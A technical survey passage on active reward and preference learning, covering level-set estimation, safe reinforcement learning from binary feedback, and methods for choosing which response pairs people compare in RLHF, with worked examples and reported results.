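| Walking | 472.9 | 444.4 | 277.0 | 459.4 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210.1 | 107.0 | 69.3 | 134.7 | 106.5 |

Batch cutting lost far less of its score than the baseline on the first two tasks. On the third, both methods lost a fifth or more, although batch cutting stayed ahead. Learning a whole reward function also took far more answers than finding one threshold. The walking task used 80 batches of ten when all the answers were correct and 120 batches when 20% were wrong.

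The experiments favoured the method because Xie and colleagues set the tolerance equal to the true error rate and flipped that share of the answers in every batch. Real mistakes would be spread less evenly. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, about a third of batches of ten would contain more than two mistakes, and the first such batch would remove the true reward. Keeping the true reward through 120 batches with 95% confidence would require tolerating up to seven wrong answers in each batch. That is too lenient to be useful, because a reward function and its opposite could both be kept.

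Larger batches would help because the share of wrong answers varies less between them. The tolerance can also be approximate. On the walking task with 20% wrong answers, setting it to 30% made little difference, while setting it to zero reduced performance considerably.

### Tracking uncertainty in a neural reward model

Estimating information gain requires sampling reward functions from a posterior. This is easy with a few weights, but a neural network has too many parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses a small network with more than 4,000 parameters. A Gaussian posterior over all of them would need a covariance matrix with over 16 million entries.

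Their method, PreferenceEKF, lets the parameters vary in only 200 directions, which cuts the matrix to 40,000 entries. To find these directions, the program trains the network briefly on eight initial comparisons and records how its parameters change. After each new answer, it then updates the posterior with an extended Kalman filter, a method also used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter approximates the Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line near the current estimate and shifts the estimate in proportion to the gap between the predicted and actual answers. Each update uses only the newest answer, so the program doesn't have to retrain on the earlier ones.

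Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, including robots that run, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. After the eight initial comparisons, each learner could select 60 more from a pool of 150,000. Simulated people answered according to the Bradley-Terry model, which made roughly 5–15% of the answers wrong. They scored each learner by how well it predicted new answers throughout learning, and repeated every task 12 times.

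PreferenceEKF took about 12 minutes when it chose its queries by information gain. The most accurate of the other four methods, which samples possible values for the network's last layer, took 780 minutes and scored about the same. The next table shows how much each method gained from choosing its queries instead of drawing them at random.

| Method | Gain in score from choosing queries | p-value |
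|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Sampling the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around one trained network) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

For PreferenceEKF, the gain from choosing queries was too small to rule out chance. The learning method had a larger effect than the choice of queries. When both methods chose their queries, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the five separately trained networks, so with random queries it would still be about 0.04 ahead of them.

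Better predictions did not clearly lead to better behaviour either. When Zhou and Biyik trained robots on the rewards learned by the active methods, the robots all performed about equally well. They also repeated the reward-learning test with comparisons crowdsourced from real people. None of the methods predicted these answers well, and choosing queries actively did not improve the predictions. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which a method designed to learn from one person can't represent.

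## Learning the boundary of acceptable behaviour from yes-or-no labels

Acceptability labels show where a user stops accepting the writing assistant's remarks, which the comparisons in the previous section do not. When remarks vary in several ways, that threshold is no longer a single number. A user might accept bluntness up to 638 at one criticism per page, but only up to 420 at ten. On a chart of these two qualities, the threshold is a curve between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and with eight qualities it is a seven-dimensional surface.

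The designer could hold the other qualities fixed, search for the user's bluntness limit, and repeat this for every combination of the other qualities' levels. With ten levels per quality, that takes ten searches for one other quality and ten million for seven. Most of those searches would be redundant, because a user whose bluntness limit is 638 at one criticism per page is unlikely to have a limit of 200 at two. The methods in this section assume something about how the boundary varies, so an answer about one behaviour is also evidence about others.

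### A smooth hidden score

Finding where an unknown function crosses a given value is called level-set estimation. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, developed a version for yes-or-no answers. They give each behaviour x a hidden score f(x) and assume

P(yes at x) = Φ(f(x))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic curve. The boundary is where the score is 0 for a 50% target and 0.67 for a 75% target.

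The model of the score is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth functions. After some answers, it gives every behaviour a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. It also gives a correlation between the scores of any two behaviours, which is high when they are similar, so an answer about one changes the estimate for the other. If γ is the score at the boundary, then

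P(x is below the threshold) = Φ((γ − μ) / σ)

With a 50% target, a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the model would classify the behaviour as acceptable, and the probability that this is wrong would be Φ(−0.6), or 27%. QUEST also keeps a posterior, but for one threshold on one scale.

### Why the most uncertain behaviour is a poor query

An older rule, the straddle, queries the behaviour with the largest value of 1.96σ − |μ − γ|. This favours behaviours that are close to the estimated boundary and that the model is uncertain about. Uncertainty is usually greatest at the edges of the range, where there are answers on only one side, so the straddle asks many questions there. Each answer gives a lot of information about an extreme behaviour but little about other behaviours.

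The alternative is to look one step ahead. Before asking, the program computes how a "yes" or a "no" would change the model, and weights the two cases by their probability. This is difficult with yes-or-no answers because the updated Gaussian process has no exact formula, and refitting it for every candidate query would be far too slow. Letham and colleagues found that the updated probability that a point is below the threshold does have an exact formula, given the current Gaussian model.

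The formula is simple when the target is 50% and every mean is on the boundary, so that each behaviour starts with a 50% chance of misclassification. Suppose the program queries a behaviour with standard deviation σ. After either answer, the chance of misclassifying another behaviour, whose score has correlation r with the first, is

1/2 − (1/π) arcsin(rσ / √(1 + σ²))

The table compares a query in the corner of a two-dimensional range with one in the middle. The corner query is more uncertain but has fewer neighbours.

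| | Corner | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the score | 2 | 1 |
| Neighbours with a correlation of 0.6 | 3 | 8 |
| Fall in the chance of misclassifying the behaviour queried | 35 points | 25 points |
| Fall for each neighbour | 18 points | 14 points |
| Total fall | 89 points | 137 points |

A local rule picks the corner because it counts only an answer's effect on the behaviour queried, while a global rule adds up the effects over the whole range and picks the middle. Letham and colleagues tested global rules based on the total chance of misclassification, total entropy, and the expected change in the estimated size of the region below the threshold. Choosing a query with a global rule generally took less than a second, fast enough for an experiment with a person.

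### Simulations and one person's eyesight

The researchers compared eight ways of choosing queries on simulated tasks with two, six and eight qualities. Every run started with ten quasi-random queries, which cover the range evenly without forming a grid. The results are averages over 280 runs.

With two qualities, every rule designed to find a boundary beat quasi-random queries, and the straddle and a local rule were among the best. With six and eight qualities, the straddle and the local rules did no better than quasi-random queries, and some did much worse. The global rules based on entropy and on the size of the region did best, while the one based on misclassification was less consistent.

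Choosing queries by information gain about the whole hidden score, as in the previous section, also did worse than quasi-random queries on the larger tasks. This method uses questions on behaviours that are clearly acceptable or unacceptable, where the exact score doesn't matter.

The local rules failed because they kept querying near the edges. With six qualities, 99% of the local entropy rule's queries were within 5% of an edge, compared with 47% of quasi-random queries. The quasi-random share is about what we would expect by chance, since a random point avoids all the edges with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. A single answer near the boundary is so noisy that the edges remain uncertain after many queries, so a local rule returns to them repeatedly. The global entropy rule placed 80% of its queries near an edge and still did well, so the share of edge queries doesn't fully explain the results.

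Starting with more quasi-random queries helped the local entropy rule. When 250 of the 750 queries on the six-quality task were quasi-random, it did slightly better than an entirely quasi-random design but worse than the global rules. Quasi-random queries are a strong baseline here because a boundary can run through the whole range, so queries are needed almost everywhere.

The human experiment measured contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint patterns. One of the researchers looked at 1,000 quasi-random images that varied in eight properties, such as brightness, size and position, and judged whether the scrambled half was on the left or the right. The team fitted a Gaussian process to the answers using six of the properties, then tested the query rules on answers simulated from that fitted model. The global rules again did best. However, no human answered the questions the rules chose,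 and the simulated answers came from the same family of models that the rules assume. A user whose standard changes abruptly, for instance at any mention of their grammar, would be a harder test.

The labels can also come from comparisons. Letham and colleagues point out that finding every configuration people prefer to a current baseline is the same problem. The designer of the writing assistant could choose one barely acceptable remark and ask whether each new remark is better.

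### When the designer can't choose the case

In those experiments, the program could set every property of an image. The designer of the writing assistant can choose how blunt a remark is, but not which draft the user submits next. If the user accepts harsher criticism of better drafts, the threshold for bluntness depends on the draft. Researchers call this problem contextual search. When a case (here, a draft) arrives, the searcher either picks a point to query (a level of bluntness) or skips the case.

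Suppose the threshold for acceptable bluntness is a + bc, where c is the quality of the draft from 0 to 100, and a and b are unknown. If a = 300 and b = 5, the threshold is 400 for a draft of quality 20 and 700 for one of quality 80. A "yes" to bluntness 600 on a draft of quality 50 means that a + 50b is probably above 600. Each answer gives information only about the sum a + bc at that draft's quality, so estimating a and b separately requires drafts of different quality.

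If the response curve is logistic and every query is at the threshold for its draft, the variance of the estimated threshold at quality c is, at best,

(4s²/n) × (1 + (c − c̄)²/v)

Here n is the number of answers, and c̄ and v are the mean and variance of the quality of the drafts queried. The next table shows how many answers are needed for a standard error of four settings when s is 20.

| Drafts queried | For drafts of quality 50 | For drafts of quality 80 |
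|---|---|---|
| Half at quality 47, half at 53 | 100 | 10,100 |
| Half at quality 20, half at 80 | 100 | 200 |

A designer who asks about drafts as they arrive may learn the threshold very precisely for typical drafts but know almost nothing about it for unusual ones. Skipping typical drafts and waiting for very good and very poor ones can reduce the number of answers needed by a factor of 50. This reduction relies on the threshold changing in a straight line between those extremes. If it doesn't, the designer also needs to ask about some typical drafts to learn how it changes in between.

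### Labelling actions as good or bad

In reinforcement learning, the cases a system encounters depend on its behaviour. For example, a robot that never enters the kitchen can't ask about the kitchen floor. At each step, the robot observes a state and takes an action. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, H. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023), a robot first explores without any reward, guided by a bonus for trying what it has rarely tried. The program then picks a few of the state-action pairs the robot visited, and a person labels each "good" or "bad". Finally, the program fits a model to the labels and computes a policy from the recorded experience.

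The program picks each pair by considering all the response models that nearly agree on the pairs already picked, and finding the pair where two of them differ most. If the robot passed the same doorway 100 times, a few passes are enough, because models that agree on them must nearly agree on the rest. This calculation doesn't use the labels, so the person gets all the questions in one batch. Kong and Yang call the method active learning, but it is passive in the sense used so far.

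Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed is at most proportional to

H × D² / Δ²

D measures the complexity of the response model and is proportional to the number of features for a logistic model. Δ is a noise margin, and the person's probability of answering "good" must differ from one half by more than Δ for every state-action pair. If the person is right at least 80% of the time on every pair, Δ can be 0.3. At 65%, Δ is 0.15 and the bound is four times as large.

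The bound doesn't depend on how close to optimal the final policy must be. Because of the margin, the program can identify the correct label for every pair in the pool once it has enough answers. After that, any further improvement comes from more exploration and requires no more labels.

A gradual response curve has no such margin, because some behaviours are close to the threshold. Kong and Yang also analyse a weaker condition, which allows nearly even splits between yes and no if they are rare enough. The writing assistant's user fits this condition, because the share of settings where the acceptance rate is within d of one half is about 0.16d. Under this condition, their bound on the number of labels grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted shortfall of the policy, while the number of episodes grows only as 1/ε². When ε is small enough, the bound exceeds the number of state-action pairs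 that the robot visits, so it no longer guarantees fewer labels than asking about each pair once.

In a small simulation, the method needed about 70 labels to get within 0.02 of the best policy, and a passive baseline needed about 200. With the same number of labels, reliability also affected the average error, which was 0.05 when Δ was 0.02 and 0.005 when Δ was 0.1.

The method also works with more than two answers, such as "bad", "average" and "good". The mean rating must then stay at least a fixed distance from every point where rounding would change the label. The bound has the same form as before, so the proof does not show that the finer scale needs fewer labels, although the program learns a more detailed reward.

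### Asking about unsafe actions without taking them

Kong and Yang's robot explores before it has any labels, so nothing stops it from rolling down the stairs. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, require it to avoid unsafe actions during training as well. Their algorithm, SABRE, starts with a set of possible safety rules and at least one policy that is known to be safe, such as staying still. It then repeats these steps:

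1. Discard every safety rule that contradicts a label.
2. Find the states where the remaining rules disagree about the safety of some action.
3. Train a policy to reach those states, using only policies that every remaining rule considers safe.
4. Run that policy for a batch of episodes, then ask a person to label the actions in dispute.

The algorithm updates its list of safe policies only after several rounds, to keep the proof manageable. At the end, it looks for the best policy for the actual task among those that are certain to be safe.

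The robot has to visit a state before it can ask about an action there, but it doesn't have to take the action. It can stop at the top of the stairs and ask later whether rolling forward would have been safe. This matters because the most informative queries are about actions close to the boundary, which would often be unsafe to try. Similarly, the writing assistant's designer can show a harsh remark to a reviewer before any user sees it.

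Bennett and colleagues prove that SABRE never takes an unsafe action and, with high probability, finds a policy within ε of the best safe one. The bound on labels grows with log(1/ε), and the bound on episodes grows at least as fast as 1/ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore roughly doubles the bound on labels but multiplies the bound on episodes by at least ten. Each round halves the chance that the robot reaches a state whose safety is still uncertain, much as binary search halves the remaining range. A robot that pursued its task and asked whenever it was unsure would have no such guarantee, because it might rarely visit the states where a label would resolve the uncertainty.

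These proofs hold only if the labels contain no errors and the set of candidate rules includes the correct one. If a person mislabels 1% of actions at random, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 labels is 63%, and a single mistake removes the correct rule from the set. The robot could then treat an unsafe action as certainly safe. Bennett and colleagues describe it as a major limitation that the method needs the correct rule in the set and a known safe policy.

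A yes-or-no label leaves out information that a numerical score can provide. Suppose a user rates the safety of remarks at two settings, giving +3 at 300 and +1 at 500, where zero marks the boundary. If the score falls in a straight line, it reaches zero at 600, so the two scores locate the boundary without a query near it. Two "yes" labels at the same settings show only that the boundary is above 500. The benefit of scores depends on people giving them consistently, which is harder than giving consistent labels.

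The only experiment was a small simulation with five steps per episode and four actions. Over 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions and ended with a reward close to that of a standard algorithm that ignored safety. It requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, which is at most about 280 labels. The experiment didn't test another way of choosing which labels to request, so it doesn't show how much seeking out disagreement reduced the number of labels needed.

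### Keeping a safe option for later

SABRE assumes that the robot always has a safe action available. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the counterexample of a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall, which has no safe action left. The paper's algorithm, LoBiSaRL, is designed to keep the system out of such states.

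The chance that an action is safe is a logistic function, or a similar curve, of a weighted sum of its features. The algorithm estimates the weights from noisy yes-or-no feedback. It uses the lower end of a confidence interval as a cautious estimate of the weighted sum. Early in training, when the interval is wide, it can use a second lower bound, based on an assumed limit to how quickly safety changes between similar states and actions.

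The algorithm then subtracts the most that the safety score could fall before the episode ends. This depends on how far the system departs from a known conservative policy, such as driving slowly at a constant speed. Suppose the cautious estimate is 9.5 and the required score is 6.9, a margin of 2.6. If even the conservative policy could lose 0.04 per step, it could lose 2.0 over 50 steps. That leaves 0.6 for faster or riskier driving.

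The required score is high because safety has to hold at every step. For a 95% chance that 50 independent steps are all safe, each step must be safe about 99.9% of the time, which corresponds to a score of 6.9 on the logistic curve. An answer at that score provides about 1/240 as much Fisher information as one at 50%. The system can't try the more informative actions near 50% because about half of them would be unsafe, so it has to rely more on its assumptions.

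Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL in 100 random grid worlds, where each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. The table gives the average reward, relative to an agent that ignored safety, and the average number of unsafe actions.

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Linear model of safety | 0.73 | 18.3 |
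| Checks only the current step | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

Looking ahead removed the remaining unsafe actions but reduced the reward by about a tenth. The simulated safety labels followed the kind of model that LoBiSaRL assumes, which gave it an advantage. The algorithm also receives a safety label after every action and doesn't choose which labels to request, so it offers a way to act cautiously on uncertain labels but doesn't reduce the number needed.

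### Corrections that give only a direction

A person watching a robot can correct an unsafe movement as well as label it. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let the person push the robot in a safer direction, such as left, without specifying how far. The robot uses model predictive control (MPC), which means it plans several steps ahead, takes the first step, and plans again.

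The robot considers a plan safe if a weighted sum of its features, g, is at most zero, and it has to learn the weights. It chooses the plan with the lowest total cost:

total cost = task cost − γ ln(−g)

The positive constant γ sets how strongly the robot avoids the boundary. The formula's second term grows without limit as the plan approaches the boundary, so the robot keeps some distance from it.

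If a small push to the left would lower the total cost under the person's own weights, those unknown weights must satisfy a linear inequality, which rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. Pushing harder multiplies both sides of the inequality by the same number, so only the direction of the push matters. The plane passes through the robot's current estimate of the weights because the current plan already has the lowest cost under that estimate, and a small push barely changes that cost.

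If the robot uses the centre of gravity of the remaining region as its estimate, a standard result in geometry guarantees that each correction removes at least 37% of the volume. Suppose the weights that would satisfy the person fill a millionth of the initial region, and no correction rules any of them out. After 31 corrections, the remaining region would be smaller than the satisfactory region it contains, which is impossible, so the person can make at most 30 corrections before the robot's behaviour is satisfactory.

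Xie and colleagues prove that their method either has an upper limit of this kind or detects that no weights in its model can represent the person's constraint. They tested it with people in two simulation games and on a robot arm that poured water, and report that tens of corrections were enough. Unlike SABRE, the method doesn't guarantee safety during learning. The person may have to press an emergency stop, and a correction is useful only if it comes before the robot crosses the boundary.

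Detecting a wrong model is useful because more answers can't fix it. If the robot's features include its speed but not its distance from people, no weights will make it keep its distance. However, one push in the wrong direction can also rule out the satisfactory weights, and the number of corrections alone doesn't show whether a feature is missing or a push was mistaken. To deal with missing features, Xie and colleagues suggest starting with a few features and adding more until the person is satisfied with the learned constraint.

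## Choosing which responses people compare in RLHF

A language model can write thousands of responses to one prompt, but people have time to compare only a few pairs. Since 2017, researchers have proposed rules for picking those pairs. Some rules select the pair that would teach the reward model most, while others select the pair that would be most useful for training the language model, which is often a different one.

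### Where reward models disagree

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned a reward from these choices while the robot or program learned to earn it.

The researchers chose the clips by measuring disagreement within an ensemble, a set of reward networks trained on the same answers. They showed the person the candidate pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. Suppose three networks give clip A a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of winning against clip B, and all three give clip C a 50% chance against clip D. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but the variance is 0.06 for A and B and zero for C and D. Like information gain, ensemble disagreement distinguishes pairs the program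 has yet to learn about from near-ties.

The researchers also ran ablations, removing one part of the method at a time. Choosing queries at random instead of by the rule did not consistently worsen results, and on some tasks it improved them. The researchers call the rule a crude approximation and say an ideal rule would use the expected value of each answer. For example, the networks' predictions may differ for a robot lying on its back, even though the trained robot will never end up in that position.

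Human contractors answered the chosen queries in the main experiments, but in the ablations the answers came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The study therefore doesn't show whether choosing queries saved any human labels.

Another ablation collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, which clearly hurt performance. As the players improved, they reached situations that the early clips didn't cover. In Pong, one player learned to avoid losing points but not to score any.

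### Asking only when the model is uncertain

Kaixuan Ji, Jiafan He and Quanquan Gu proposed two methods in 2024 that skip a question when the answer seems predictable. Their theoretical method, APPO, computes the uncertainty in the difference in reward between two responses and requests a comparison only if this uncertainty is above a set level. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of questions is at most proportional to d²/Δ², where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest difference in reward between the best response to a prompt and a worse one.

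The practical version, ADPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. ADPO collects a label only when the model predicts a small difference in reward between the two responses. Otherwise, it uses the model's prediction as the label. In the experiments, ADPO matched ordinary DPO with about half the labels. The labels came mainly from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts in which a language model had scored the responses.

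Selecting comparisons by uncertainty alone can produce near-duplicates, a problem Biyik and Sadigh had to avoid when choosing batches of robot comparisons. In 2024, Luckeciano Melo and colleagues therefore published BAL-PM, which combines uncertainty with a measure of how widely the chosen prompts are spread. It needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles.

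People had labelled both sets of summaries before the study began, and BAL-PM chose which of these stored labels to reveal. The reduction in labels therefore applies to real human judgements, but only for pairs that someone had already picked for comparison.

### The D-optimal rule

An older approach comes from the statistics of experimental design. The D-optimal rule chooses the pair that most reduces the overall uncertainty about the reward weights. It scores each pair by

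log(1 + w x′Sx)

- x is the list of feature differences between the two responses, φ(A) − φ(B).
- S is the covariance matrix of the estimated reward weights, which describes how uncertain they are.
- x′Sx is the variance of the predicted difference in reward (the prime turns the column x into a row).
- w is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that a person prefers A. In this formula, w does not stand for the reward weights.

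The formula follows from the Fisher information. For several weights, the information is a matrix, H, and S is approximately its inverse. One more comparison adds w xx′ to H. A standard identity in linear algebra gives

det(H + w xx′) = det(H) × (1 + w x′Sx)

The determinant of H measures how tightly the answers confine the weights. In two dimensions, the region of plausible weights is an ellipse, and its area is proportional to 1/√det(H). The rule therefore picks the pair that shrinks this area most. If the posterior is a bell curve, the information gain in nats equals half the score.

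Suppose the writing assistant's designer has estimated a user's weight on specificity with a standard error of 0.2, and the weight on gentleness with a standard error of 1. The table shows the score for pairs that differ by one unit in a single feature.

| Feature that differs | Chance that the user prefers A | w | x′Sx | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 50% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| Gentleness | 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.223 |
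| Gentleness | 95% | 0.0475 | 1 | 0.046 |

Even when the designer is 95% sure of the answer, a comparison about gentleness scores more than four times as high as a comparison about specificity where the designer gives each answer a 50% chance. The comparison about gentleness where each answer has a 50% chance would shrink the area of the ellipse by about 11%.

The same identity explains why methods such as APPO eventually stop requesting judgements. Suppose there are ten features, x has a length of at most 1, H starts as the identity matrix, and the designer asks a question only when w x′Sx is at least 0.05. Each question then raises log det(H) by at least 0.049, but after N questions log det(H) can't exceed 10 log(1 + N/40). Both bounds can hold only if N is at most about 550, so the designer never asks more questions than that, however many pairs arrive.

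Language models have far more than ten features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B. With fewer than 4,096 comparisons, some combinations of weights have no data, so their uncertainty depends entirely on the prior.

Several recent RLHF methods use the D-optimal rule or the closely related G-optimal rule, which minimises the largest value of x′Sx over all the pairs. One D-optimal method also chooses which annotator to ask.

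### Pairs whose order is still in doubt

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that the D- and G-optimal rules select pairs by how uncertain the difference in reward is, even when it is already clear which response is better. If the confidence interval for response A's reward minus response B's runs from 1 to 5, it is wide but A is certainly better, whereas an interval from −0.2 to 0.4 is narrow but either response could be better. They argue for asking about pairs whose confidence interval still includes zero.

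Their goal is to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a fixed pool. If g is the true difference in reward for a pair, the program has to reduce its standard error to a fraction of |g|. The ideal way to divide the questions among the pairs therefore minimises the largest value of

x′Sx / g²

The g² in the denominator gives near-ties priority. The G-optimal rule leaves it out.

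In an example based on one of their proofs, ten pairs of responses share no features, so an answer about one pair doesn't help with the others. The difference in reward is 1 for nine pairs and 0.1 for the tenth. A pair is settled when its estimated difference is two standard errors from zero, which takes about 20 answers for each of the nine clear pairs and 1,604 for the near-tie. Stopping work on each pair once it is settled takes about 1,800 answers in total. The G-optimal rule takes about 19,900 because it keeps the estimates for all ten pairs equally precise until the near-tie is settled.

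Zhao and Jun's main algorithm isn't given g in advance. It collects some initial answers, estimates the reward weights, and then works in rounds. In each round it drops the pairs whose order seems clear and recalculates how to divide the next questions among the pairs. At the end it asks every question from these rounds again and fits the final reward model to the new answers, because the confidence intervals are valid only if the questions were chosen without looking at the answers used in the fit. Repeating the questions doubles the number of labels needed for the main rounds.

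They prove that, with high probability, the final model correctly predicts the preferred response in every pair. The main term in the number of labels is proportional to the smallest achievable value of the ratio above, and a matching lower bound shows that no method with the same guarantee can do much better. The gap between the two bounds widens as rewards become more extreme. Ignoring logarithms and fixed constants, the main term is at most 2.8 times the quantity in the lower bound if no difference in reward exceeds 3, and at most 19 times if the limit is 5.

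The guarantee is of little practical use at realistic problem sizes. With 100 pairs, 15 features and reward differences of up to 1, the formula requires more than six million labels for the initial stage alone at 95% confidence. In an experiment of this size, Zhao and Jun used a simplified version of the algorithm with 75 initial labels.

They also propose a simpler rule that needs no initial stage. If D is half the width of the confidence interval and ĝ is the estimated difference in reward, the program picks the pair with the largest value of

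D − |ĝ|

A pair's score is how far its interval would have to shrink on each side to exclude zero. A near-tie scores low if its interval is narrow, so the rule doesn't always pick the pair closest to a tie.

The main test of the simpler rule used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, in which people had chosen between two responses. The reward model was a weighted sum of features from a frozen language model, Gemma 2 2B, and it received labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the reward model predicted held-out choices better with the simpler rule than with five alternatives. The D-optimal rule did well early and then improved slowly, while picking the pair with the smallest estimated difference started slowly and caught up later. Zhao and Jun say the D-optimal rule slowed because it doesn't use people's answers. In their formula the answers do affect the choice through w, but w barely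 changes when all the differences in reward are small.

Each pair in this dataset has only one stored answer, so a program can't ask 1,604 people about the same near-tie and has to learn from other pairs with similar features. The held-out choices are also single answers, so which choice counts as correct on a near-tie is partly chance.

In another test, each learned reward model chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models, rather than people, scored the choices. The new rule scored higher on average than all five alternatives, but its lead over the D-optimal rule was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

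Zhao and Jun tested the main algorithm only on simulated answers. The simulation favoured the better response 65–73% of the time in 60 of the pairs and 51–52% of the time in the other 40. After both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, the algorithm had settled more pairs than any alternative. Always asking about the closest pair did worst by far, because the near-ties all tested the same combination of weights, so the answers gave little information about other combinations.

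### Pairs with a large predicted gap

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite, choosing pairs in which one response is much better than the other because these make clearer training examples. It builds on the "delta learning hypothesis" that the difference in quality within a pair matters more for training than how good the responses are.

For each prompt, 30 language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters write a response. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicts a reward for each one, with upper and lower bounds. The program then selects two of the 30 responses for labelling and updates the ensemble after every 64 prompts. Melikidze and colleagues propose two selection rules:

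- DRTS draws a random reward for every response from between its bounds and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and takes the lowest.
- DeltaUCB takes the two responses with the largest possible difference, from the upper bound of one to the lower bound of the other.

The researchers compared these rules with several others on the UltraFeedback prompts. For each rule, they used the selected pairs to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the average quality of the preferred and rejected responses on a scale from 1 to 5 and the gain in benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

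| How the pair is selected | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be best (DTS) | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best and worst of all 30, after scoring each one | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
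| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model (DeltaQwen) | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as significant. By that standard, large gaps between paired responses clearly helped the language model. DTS found excellent responses but paired them with others that were almost as good, and the language model trained on these pairs did worse than one trained on random pairs.

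The claim that one sixth of the data is enough comes from the language model results. The language model scored higher with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 random pairs. To match the original dataset, reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs, or about a third less data.

The advantage for reward models is also less certain than it appears in the table. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gain was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as for random pairs. The language model's gains also fell, to 0.114 and 0.101, but were still more than twice the gain from random pairs. The best training settings differed between the language model and the reward model, which may explain some of the drop.

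DeltaQwen uses no labels and instead assumes that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters writes a better response than one with 0.6 billion. It still had the highest average gain for the language model, mostly because of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another language model judges the responses. On the other three benchmarks, which test mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness, the average gain was 0.077 for DeltaQwen, 0.083 for DRTS and 0.036 for random pairs. DeltaQwen did much worse at training reward models, and its advantage disappeared with two alternatives to DPO. Still, its result with ordinary DPO suggests that much of the benefit comes from pairing strong and weak responses, regardless of the source of the labels.

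A language model, Qwen 3 235B, labelled all the pairs in these experiments in place of people. It scored each response for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average counted as preferred. On a benchmark with human judgements, the model agreed with people 62.7% of the time. The ensemble that predicted the rewards also used features from a reward model already trained on preference data. A team without such a model might need more labels to predict which gaps were large.

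### Prompts with varied responses

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes preference variance as a measure for selecting prompts instead of pairs of responses. If every response to "Are you an AI assistant?" is a version of "yes", comparing them teaches a model little. A request for help with hacking can produce anything from a refusal to full instructions, so comparing those responses can teach the model more.

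To estimate a prompt's preference variance, a program generates five responses, scores them with a reward model, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert each pair's scores into the probability p that one response beats the other. The estimate is the average of (p − 1/2)² over all pairs. It is close to 0 when the responses have similar scores and can't exceed 0.25.

| Rewards of the five responses | Largest gap | Preference variance |
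|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.003 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 0.093 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.129 |

A rule based on the largest gap would treat the last two prompts as equal. Preference variance favours the one whose responses differ throughout.

Guo and colleagues support the measure by proving that the DPO gradient, which determines how much a prompt changes the language model, is at most a constant times the cube root of the preference variance. The cube root makes this a weak bound. The last prompt in the table has about 42 times the variance of the first, but its bound is only about 3.5 times higher.

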